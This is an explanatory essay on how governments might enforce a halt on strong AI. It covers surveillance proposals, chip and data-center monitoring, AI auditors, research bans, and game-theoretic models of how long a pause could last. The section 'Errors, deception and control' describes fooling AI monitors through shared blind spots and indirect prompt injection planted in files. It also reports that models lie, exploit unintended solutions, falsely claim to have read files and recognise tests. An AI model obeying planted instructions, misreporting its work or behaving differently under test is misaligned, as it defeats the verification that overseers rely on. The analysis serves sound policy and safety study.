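The Nanny would also be a strong AI, so it could prevent only later ones. Turchin and colleagues therefore list it among the solutions with one AI rather than those with none. They think creating it would require a world government. Goertzel partly agrees, but adds that a single party might install a Nanny without asking anyone else. Turchin and colleagues also mention "AI police", a global surveillance system that might consist of many limited AI services. This would suit a ban better, since it might not need anything more intelligent than a human.

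### Bostrom's "freedom tag"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, a technology that would probably devastate civilisation unless people governed themselves very differently. One of his examples is a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and batteries. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance.

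Bostrom illustrates what monitoring might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches the video. The officer can ask for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

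Bostrom does not say that governments should do this. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. If the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He says stronger surveillance and global governance would protect against many dangers, but he does not judge whether this protection outweighs the harm. Critics sometimes overlook that he withholds judgement. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks the proposal, describing it as a universal remedy, and its writer conceded in the discussion that this wording was sloppy.

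The tags would be most useful if individuals could build strong AI at home, and much less useful against a government that was building it, because the government would run the monitoring stations. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much when the danger comes from states, and thinks it could make conflicts between them worse.

### What AI would do in a present-day regime

A specialised image classifier, like the one Joshua Clymer built, is enough to find large data centers in satellite images. Clymer's classifier missed small sites, but a more intelligent program might have missed them too, because a few chips in an ordinary office leave little for a satellite to photograph. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, but this too would mainly help with large sites.

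Software can flag unusual chip sales and shipments, much as banks look for fraud. Some checks don't need AI. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. On H100s running at half their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, so a provider might raise a warning at 280,000. A customer could avoid the warning by using several providers, unless the providers shared their totals.

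Power records are harder to interpret. According to Ansari, no published study shows how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Power monitoring would also miss small training runs. BLOOM, an open language model about as large as GPT-3, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts during training.

The classifier that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy is also specialised. Its developers tested it on ten model designs, and its accuracy falls when someone spreads a training run over several providers. A more capable classifier might catch more cheaters, but better measurements would probably help more.

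Reading code and logs is different, because the reader has to understand them. A human inspector could do this but might remember a rival's secrets. Governments can erase an AI inspector's memory when it finishes, and they can limit what it reports. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The owner of the code starts an AI auditor inside a sealed computing environment. Both sides can examine the auditor's software beforehand.
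2. The other side sends the auditor a question that it can answer with true or false.
3. The auditor searches the owner's files and reads whatever it needs.
4. It returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
5. The auditor and the owner both sign a digital fingerprint of everything the auditor has read, so neither can change the record later.

An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is enough for a short password but not for a 256-bit encryption key.

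Rowstron tested the prototype auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were secret. The auditor checked five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. As a control, Rowstron substituted the wrong code, and the auditor could distinguish it from the right code. The result is promising, but substituting the wrong code is much cruder than disguising a forbidden training run as a permitted one.

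The audit's quality depends heavily on the model. A small model can run entirely inside the sealed environment, but Rowstron says good results currently often require a frontier model running elsewhere, whose provider then sees some of the secret material. In time, AI chips with suitable security features could also run a frontier model inside the sealed environment.

AI inspectors could become more useful as AI does more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that AI systems working on chips or algorithms keep logs of their actions and observations for a trusted verifier. Thousands of such systems working around the clock would produce more logs than any human team could read.

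### Would a ban need what it forbids?

The argument that monitoring is circular has four premises:

1. To prevent strong AI, governments have to monitor every computer that someone could use to build it.
2. There are too many of these for people and simple software to monitor.
3. Only an AI close to strong AI could do the rest of the work.
4. Governments would have to develop this AI, although the ban forbids it.

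The first premise is reasonable, but the number of computers to monitor depends on how much hardware a dangerous project needs. If monitoring software wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases at each check, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how many cases it has to check.

| What governments have to watch | Number | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | 17 to 66 |
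| Clusters of 16 chips, if owners split up all 20.2 million AI chips this way | 1.3 million | 63,000 |
| Everyone on Earth | 8 billion | 400 million |

The second premise is false for large data centers. Human inspectors could investigate 66 alarms, or even live at the sites. Twenty resident inspectors at each of 1,325 sites would be 26,500 people, fewer than the New York City police. There are probably more sites than that, but several times as many inspectors would still be affordable.

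The premise that monitoring would depend on AI tools is much more plausible for small clusters and home computers. If officers spent five minutes on each alarm, 400 million alarms would take about four million officers a full working day. A worldwide system of this kind would need far more accurate software.

But monitoring software can be more accurate without being close to strong AI. In Bostrom's scenario, AI only picks out suspicious behaviour and humans decide what to do. Language models can already check whether a program trains another model. The third premise is strongest if governments also have to recognise dangerous ideas, because to tell which new algorithms would lead to strong AI, a monitor may need to understand the subject nearly as well as the people who could invent them.

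The fourth premise is false if existing models are good enough for monitoring, because both the 2025 draft agreement and the hardwired pause would let people keep using them. Specialised software could also comply with the rules. Training a standard image classifier on ImageNet, for example, takes a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below the draft agreement's lower threshold.

A monitoring AI that stopped improving could still fall behind the people it watches. Cheaters could use the same models to hide, and a secret project that made progress might eventually have a better one. Goertzel's answer is to make his Nanny much smarter than the people it watches, like a person supervising a room full of chimps. A ban on strong AI would rule out such a monitor, so governments would have to find a secret project before it succeeded. This is feasible if the project needs a large data center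 and much harder if it doesn't.

The circularity argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban that depends on watching millions of small computers, but a weak one if only a few hundred or a few thousand large sites need to be watched.

### Errors, deception and control

If every site used the same AI monitor, a cheater who found a blind spot could exploit it at all of them, because copies of one model make the same mistakes, unlike human inspectors. A cheater with a copy of the model could look for blind spots in private. Governments could reduce this danger by using several different models and sending people to check a random sample of the results.

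A cheater could also use indirect prompt injection, hiding text in a file, such as an order to ignore errors, in the hope that the AI monitor will obey it. Rowstron says that nobody can keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to do its job. The prototype relies on deterrence instead. The signed record shows what the auditor read, so the owner can't later deny having planted the instructions. But only the owner can decrypt the full report. No court could force a superpower to hand it over, as one might force a company, so a treaty would need to let both sides open the report in a secure place if they disagreed about a result.

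AI monitors might also misbehave without anyone causing them to. Scher and colleagues write that current models lie to their users and exploit unintended solutions to tasks, despite their developers' efforts. An AI inspector might report that it had read a file when it hadn't, or answer "true" because this was the quickest way to finish. Governments can catch some of this by mixing in cases with known answers, as Rowstron did. This works less well with models that can recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra did about half the time.

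These failures would do less damage if the AI could only report what it found. If it could also switch off data centers, one mistake or successful attack could cause great harm before anyone intervened. Letting humans decide would be slower, but a large training run takes months, so governments would normally have time.

Both sides would have to trust the supplier of an AI monitor, as they would with chips, because the monitor might overlook violations by the country that built it. In Rowstron's prototype, the owner of the code chooses the outside model, but letting one side choose would be unacceptable in a treaty. Each country could instead run its own model on the same files inside the sealed environment and investigate when the models' answers differed.

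The sealed environment has to be secure too. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip in 2020. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies. An intelligence agency would have far more resources than a student, so for now AI inspectors can supplement human inspectors but shouldn't replace them where the stakes are highest.

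### Watching facilities or people

People who fear authoritarian government may object that a ban would give states a powerful new reason for surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates more, partly because advanced AI could be used for mass surveillance and oppression. Turchin and colleagues cite advice not to suggest draconian surveillance at all, because doing so makes the effort to promote beneficial AI look like the problem.

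Supporters of a ban can reply that chip inspectors would monitor facilities rather than people. Hardly anyone keeps $500,000 worth of AI chips at home, and an inspector who counts chips in a data center learns nothing about anyone's private life. This is a good reply as long as dangerous projects need large sites and inspectors check only the hardware.

Privacy is harder to protect once inspectors read AI companies' logs, which contain conversations in which people discuss their health, work and politics. An AI inspector that answers only true or false would hide most of this from foreign officials. But a government that controlled the questions could ask whether a particular person had criticised it as easily as whether a company had trained a forbidden model, so the rules would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

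Restricting research would also shift monitoring from facilities to people. The draft agreement would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden work on algorithms. Even if this affected only a few thousand specialists, it would involve monitoring what they think and say as well as what equipment they own.

The reply fails completely if people can build strong AI on hardware that millions own. Governments would then have to monitor homes or give up on enforcement. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Mark Walker's argument that people will sabotage mass surveillance unless it respects their privacy. He suggests automatically removing private details from the data, but Sotala and Yampolskiy think this can't work, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Other writers propose letting citizens record the authorities in return, which might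 expose some abuses but would not restore anyone's privacy.

Governments could build a surveillance system early and leave most of it unused. Bostrom considers this option because a reliable system would take years to build, while the need for it might arise within days. He acknowledges that even an unused system could make oppression more likely, since a future government would only have to switch it on.

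## Could AI research itself be restricted?

The 2025 draft agreement would restrict AI research as well as training, because better algorithms would steadily weaken its compute limits. This would mean controlling what people study and publish, in addition to how they use chips.

### How fast does a compute limit weaken?

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) based this estimate on more than 200 results, from 2012 to 2023, on tests of how well models predict text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, though the data were compatible with anything from five to 14 months.

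Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, b is the quality of the algorithms, and the logarithm is natural. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold fall.

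Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found a much faster decline. For a series of benchmark scores, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run to have reached each score shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, whereas the others include some of the gains from later stages, such as teaching models to reason. Scher also counts distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis in 2025. Distillation lets developers catch up with an existing model using much less compute, but it doesn't help them surpass the best one. The 60-fold rate is therefore a reasonable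 warning about how soon someone could match an existing dangerous model with little compute. It probably overstates how soon someone could use little compute to build a model more capable than any that exists.

The highest figure, an apparent 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach one score level, is also unreliable. A commenter on Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer. Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

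A model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's upper limit, would need a hundredfold reduction to fall below 10²² and escape the rules completely. The time this takes is log(100) divided by the logarithm of the yearly reduction:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
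| Epoch AI, informal guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 20 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 13 months |

After that, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train such a model in a week or two.

Algorithmic progress might slow if governments capped the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was about six times as efficient in experiments with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs, which a cap would prevent. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme case of this kind, capabilities would eventually stagnate without more compute. But they add that researchers short of compute might develop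 methods that make better use of small runs. The transformer experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the pattern may not hold at the scale that matters for a cap.

A writer at Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A research ban that covered only algorithms would still allow developers to improve their training data.

### Would a compute limit slow the research too?

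Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but a limit on compute could still allow much AI research because many ideas can be tested with few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The published experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and sixteen H100s at half their peak speed could repeat them in an hour and a half.

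These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in big ones, so researchers who can't run large tests may not know which of their ideas are good. Experiments also use about 2.5 times as much compute each year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028, and strict limits would then be a bigger obstacle. Barnett still concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because researchers would learn to use their chips more efficiently.

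### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run over many small sites. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

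Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce restrictions on AI research because few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They added up the people credited in the announcements and technical papers of six leading models and got 2,708, with totals ranging from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. Some companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge.

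The low figures count people who do the work now. Many others could learn it during a ban that lasted decades. But a secret project that started soon would have to recruit from a small group, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that other governments might notice if top researchers joined it. Researchers could, however, move to countries that refuse to cooperate, where inspectors could no longer interview them.

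### How governments could check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Scher looks for ways to detect three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups working on their own.

Scher assumes that most people and companies would obey the law, and informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then with 10% of the effort the hundredfold reduction would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at the threefold rate, and 11 years at the 60-fold rate. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and some might have government funding. Still, a research ban could cause a long delay even if some people broke it.

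Scher lists 28 measures and describes the limits of many of them, but gives no probabilities of detection. The main ones are:

| Measure | How it would work | How far governments could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | People report secret work through protected channels, perhaps for a reward | Ready to use and among the best ways to find secret projects, but somebody has to come forward |
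| Intelligence | Agencies watch likely researchers, hiring and chip rentals | Also among the best, but research leaves few physical traces apart from chips |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers, perhaps with their home country overseeing | Easy to start, but people can lie and polygraphs are not reliable |
| Searches | Inspectors look for notes and records of experiments | Useful once there is a suspect, if nobody warns the suspect first |
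| Signed declarations | Five or more employees certify that their organisation does no forbidden research | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheater |
| AI review of code | Software checks research code and reports only possible violations | Among the best for known organisations, but inspectors must confirm that it sees everything and that nobody can trick it |
| Review of training runs | Inspectors look for methods that were unknown before the ban | Keeps new methods off monitored chips, but not off hidden ones |
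| Monitoring of inference | Software looks for forbidden research in what people ask AI models to do | Users can disguise their work, and almost every relevant chip has to be covered |
| Tests of new models | Inspectors look for unexplained gains in capability | A reason to investigate further, but no proof, and no use against a secret model |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a scientist in a secret government laboratory might risk prison or worse by speaking out, so money alone may not be enough.

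Chip controls would help enforce the research ban if inspectors reviewed training runs. A group that discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips might still need a large cluster to train a frontier model with it. Inspectors who saw an unfamiliar method in that training run would know that somebody had done forbidden research. This check would fail if the algorithm were so efficient that the group could train the model on its hidden chips.

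Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

### Forbidden and permitted research

It is hard to say where forbidden research begins. A faster way of doing the same arithmetic could help a hospital train a program to read X-rays, or help someone train a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would restrict only work that advances general capabilities or undermines verification, and that its research body would answer questions and adjust the boundary. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, which would prevent many accidental violations. Officials would still have to predict what a piece of research might lead to, which Scher admits is difficult. A vague boundary also makes violations harder to detect. Software can look for signs that a chip is training a model, but it can't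 easily identify which experiments belong to a forbidden project.

A ban on teaching and publishing would also limit academic freedom. Scher and colleagues accept that limit as necessary and point out that American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. Nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb design because companies and universities worldwide already have much of the knowledge. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and prefer automated checks, with humans reviewing only what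 is flagged as suspicious.

Governments can't recall published research, including the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Supporters of a ban can reply that this isn't necessary, because anyone using only known methods would still need a forbidden amount of compute to surpass today's best models. Officials would review new results before publication, and companies would have to protect their unpublished methods. Scher thinks people relying on public knowledge might be several months behind the frontier. But an important algorithm can be a small idea that one employee can remember, and a single leak would be permanent. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a ban that started later would need lower compute limits from the start.

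### AI systems that do the research

Watching a few thousand experts would not be enough if AI systems could replace them, and AI systems already do part of the research at Anthropic. A secret project, which now needs both experts and chips, would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

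Scher proposes preventing anyone from developing a model that could automate forbidden research. For example, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and ban any model that scored too well on tests of AI research. Chips could be set to run only approved models. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

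These measures would be much more useful before a model that could do AI research exists than after. Limits on training data don't affect models that developers have already trained on huge amounts of code, and nobody can reliably establish the limits of a model's capabilities. Restrictions on chips work only where governments have found the chips. If such a model escaped, governments would have to find every small cluster able to run it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even eight H100s.

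## How long could a halt last?

A halt fails if someone who breaks it reaches the forbidden capability before anyone can respond. Arms-control specialists call the time needed to reach that capability "breakout time". The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

A country's AI breakout time depends on its chips and algorithms, and both can improve during a halt. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 12 months on all the chips a country owns today. If the country's computing power doubles every six months, the same run would take about three weeks after two years. Better algorithms would shorten it further.

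### Gan's model of a two-country pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how long two rivals could keep up a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind agree to stop improving their frontier models but continue safety research. When the follower isn't pausing, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, a process called diffusion.

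If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need more than six months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan's main example also lets research accelerate. It uses the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. These figures imply that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured that share directly.

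If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but the time needed to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its pace. The follower could therefore catch up in 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and in 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring that takes ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

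Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. So both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would gain more by cheating undetected.

Monitoring discovers cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. If the cheater needs w months to catch up, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater ends up in the race it could have avoided. The pause holds if two conditions are met:

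- Cheating doesn't pay: m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w, or about 0.383 / w. The 2.2 is what successful cheating gains over a race, and the 1.5 is what the pause gains over a race.
- Monitoring is worth its cost: 27m ≤ 1.5, so m can be at most 0.056. The 27 is the assumed cost to each country of one finding per month.

Monitoring can deter cheating without costing each country more than it gains from the pause only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9.

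| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It never holds |

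Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. With a lower risk, both countries would pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring marks where the model stops applying, not where cooperation breaks down. After that point, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart at 36 months.

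### What the dates depend on

Gan describes these dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the values the model assigns to survival and to control over AI, and the monitoring cost is invented. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation a leader that waited all 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating.

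The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success. It complies because it would lose the benefits of the pause if it were caught. A government that feared extinction would want cheating to be much less likely to succeed. Reducing the chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which is over three times what either country would pay for in the example.

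If computing power grows during a pause, monitoring has to improve just to provide the same protection. This is the most important conclusion for a treaty, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If governments stopped the growth in computing power, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking. But Gan assumes that capability research stops in both countries while they comply. If other researchers found better algorithms during the pause, the time available to respond would still shrink.

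### How governments could lose the option of a halt

Governments might also wait so long that they could no longer impose a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips or new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips |
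| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

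These ratings are the judgements of Barnett, who works for the institute that wrote the 2025 draft agreement. They are still plausible, because a government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm worldwide. The problems also make each other worse. For example, untracked chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

Preventing a dangerous model is much easier than containing one, because training takes far more chips than running the finished model. Deleting the model might not solve the problem, because developers routinely make many copies of the weights on different machines during training and save earlier versions. Even if a company deleted every copy, it might have no way to prove this to a rival government. Other states would then have to monitor what people ran on even small clusters, in case a copy had survived.

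Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, so governments could miss their chance before any model could cause a disaster by itself. They might not notice, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or say how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett recommends early measures well short of a halt, such as tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power rather than buy hardware. Even so, countries that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect.

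### Would a pause store up a later jump?

A common objection to a pause is that it could make later development more dangerous. If chips keep accumulating while training is forbidden, developers can start much larger runs as soon as the pause ends. This is called hardware overhang. If total AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported, it would grow about 120-fold during a five-year pause. Safety researchers might then have only months to study a series of models that would otherwise have appeared over several years.

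AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then returned rapidly to its old trend. It found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. The performance of optical cables fits the expected pattern better, but progress had paused for technical reasons, because engineers needed three improvements to work together before they could move to the next design.

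American Prohibition offers limited evidence on whether costs fall suddenly after a halt ends. The government banned alcohol in 1920 and fully lifted the ban in 1933, while industrial methods kept improving. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a reply acknowledged that something similar might have happened with the US navy between the world wars, but not with the navies of other great powers.

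AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that they no longer expect to grow. Demand for the input also falls when one of its main customers has to stop.

These reasons apply less well to a ban on AI training that lets companies keep running their models, because the companies would still have customers and revenue and would still want more chips. A reader of the AI Impacts post added that many technologies are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The historical record is a good reason not to assume a jump would happen, but it contains no close precedent for this kind of pause.

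A jump might not even increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, models a company that pauses during an 18-month surge in AI capability and learns nothing about safety while it waits. The pause prolongs the danger from the model the company already has, but the company resumes with more computing power, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous stages. If the pause begins before month 12.8, the time saved outweighs the prolonged danger and the total risk falls, while a later pause raises it. This result depends on the danger of developing stronger models rising only in proportion to the speed of development. If haste makes each step more dangerous, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful.

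Supporters of a halt can also reply that governments needn't let the chips accumulate. Governments could limit production, which the 2025 draft agreement would allow, or replace chips, as in the hardwired pause. Either measure would remove much of the hardware overhang and lengthen breakout time. Production limits would also leave fewer chips for running existing models, making AI services scarcer and more expensive. Neither measure would prevent an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers develop better methods during the halt and apply them all at once when it ends.

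### Months, a decade or several decades

Estimates of how long a halt could last range from a few months to several decades, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about chips and algorithms.

| Proposal or estimate | Length | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses alone (Scher and colleagues) | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up | Rivals keep using theirs | Rivals keep improving them |
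| Training limits without research limits (Barnett) | A few months | Governments monitor large clusters | Progress continues |
| A two-country pause (Gan) | 19 months in the main example | Computing power doubles every six months | Capability research stops |
| The United States and China pause without enforcing the ban elsewhere (Scher and colleagues) | A couple of years | Other countries can still acquire them | Other countries keep improving them |
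| *AI 2040*, explained below | 5 years | Both countries declare them and allow inspections | Research is open to the other side |
| The hardwired pause | 10 years or more | Owners retire training chips | Cheating still requires a large cluster |
| The 2025 draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Potentially decades | Governments track and monitor them | Governments restrict research |

The shorter figures are mostly estimates of when a halt would stop working, while the longer ones are its supporters' goals. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short to make superintelligence safe. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which governments could end early if researchers made good progress.

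*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries make an agreement in 2029, let AI reach the level of the best human experts, and pause there from 2035 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers behind the plan think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. The pause would start with models much more capable than today's, so governments would probably have to monitor inference as well as training.

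Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also think a ban can't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect that someone would eventually evade the ban or find a much more efficient way to build AI. They want the ban to last several decades because their plan depends on biotechnology producing, in that time, much more intelligent people who might be able to build a superintelligence safely.

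Algorithms probably matter most for a halt meant to last decades. Suppose that advancing today's frontier takes 300,000 chips, and that other states can no longer reliably find a hidden cluster once 1,000 chips are enough. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, 1,000 chips would be enough in about five years, and at tenfold a year, in about two and a half. For the halt to last ten years, governments would have to keep the yearly reduction below about 1.8-fold, and for 30 years, below about 1.2-fold.

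A strict research ban might prolong a halt by slowing algorithmic progress. If progress fell to a tenth of its present rate, the computing power needed to train a given AI system would fall about 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold, though the real slowdown would probably be smaller. A halt lasting several decades is therefore possible in theory, but only if governments can control research as well as chips.

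### How a halt would end

In the best-planned ending, governments would lift the halt because agreed conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues describe a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues give more specific conditions of their own, such as a long record of solving alignment problems.

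It would be hard to judge whether the conditions for ending a halt had been met, because researchers could test their methods only on weaker systems while it lasted. Companies that wanted to restart might interpret the evidence too generously. But a ban can also outlast its purpose. AI Impacts points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the banned industry has probably lost money and influence.

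A fixed end date avoids arguments about whether the conditions have been met, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers who are confident that an agreement won't be renewed can use its last months to prepare for faster development.

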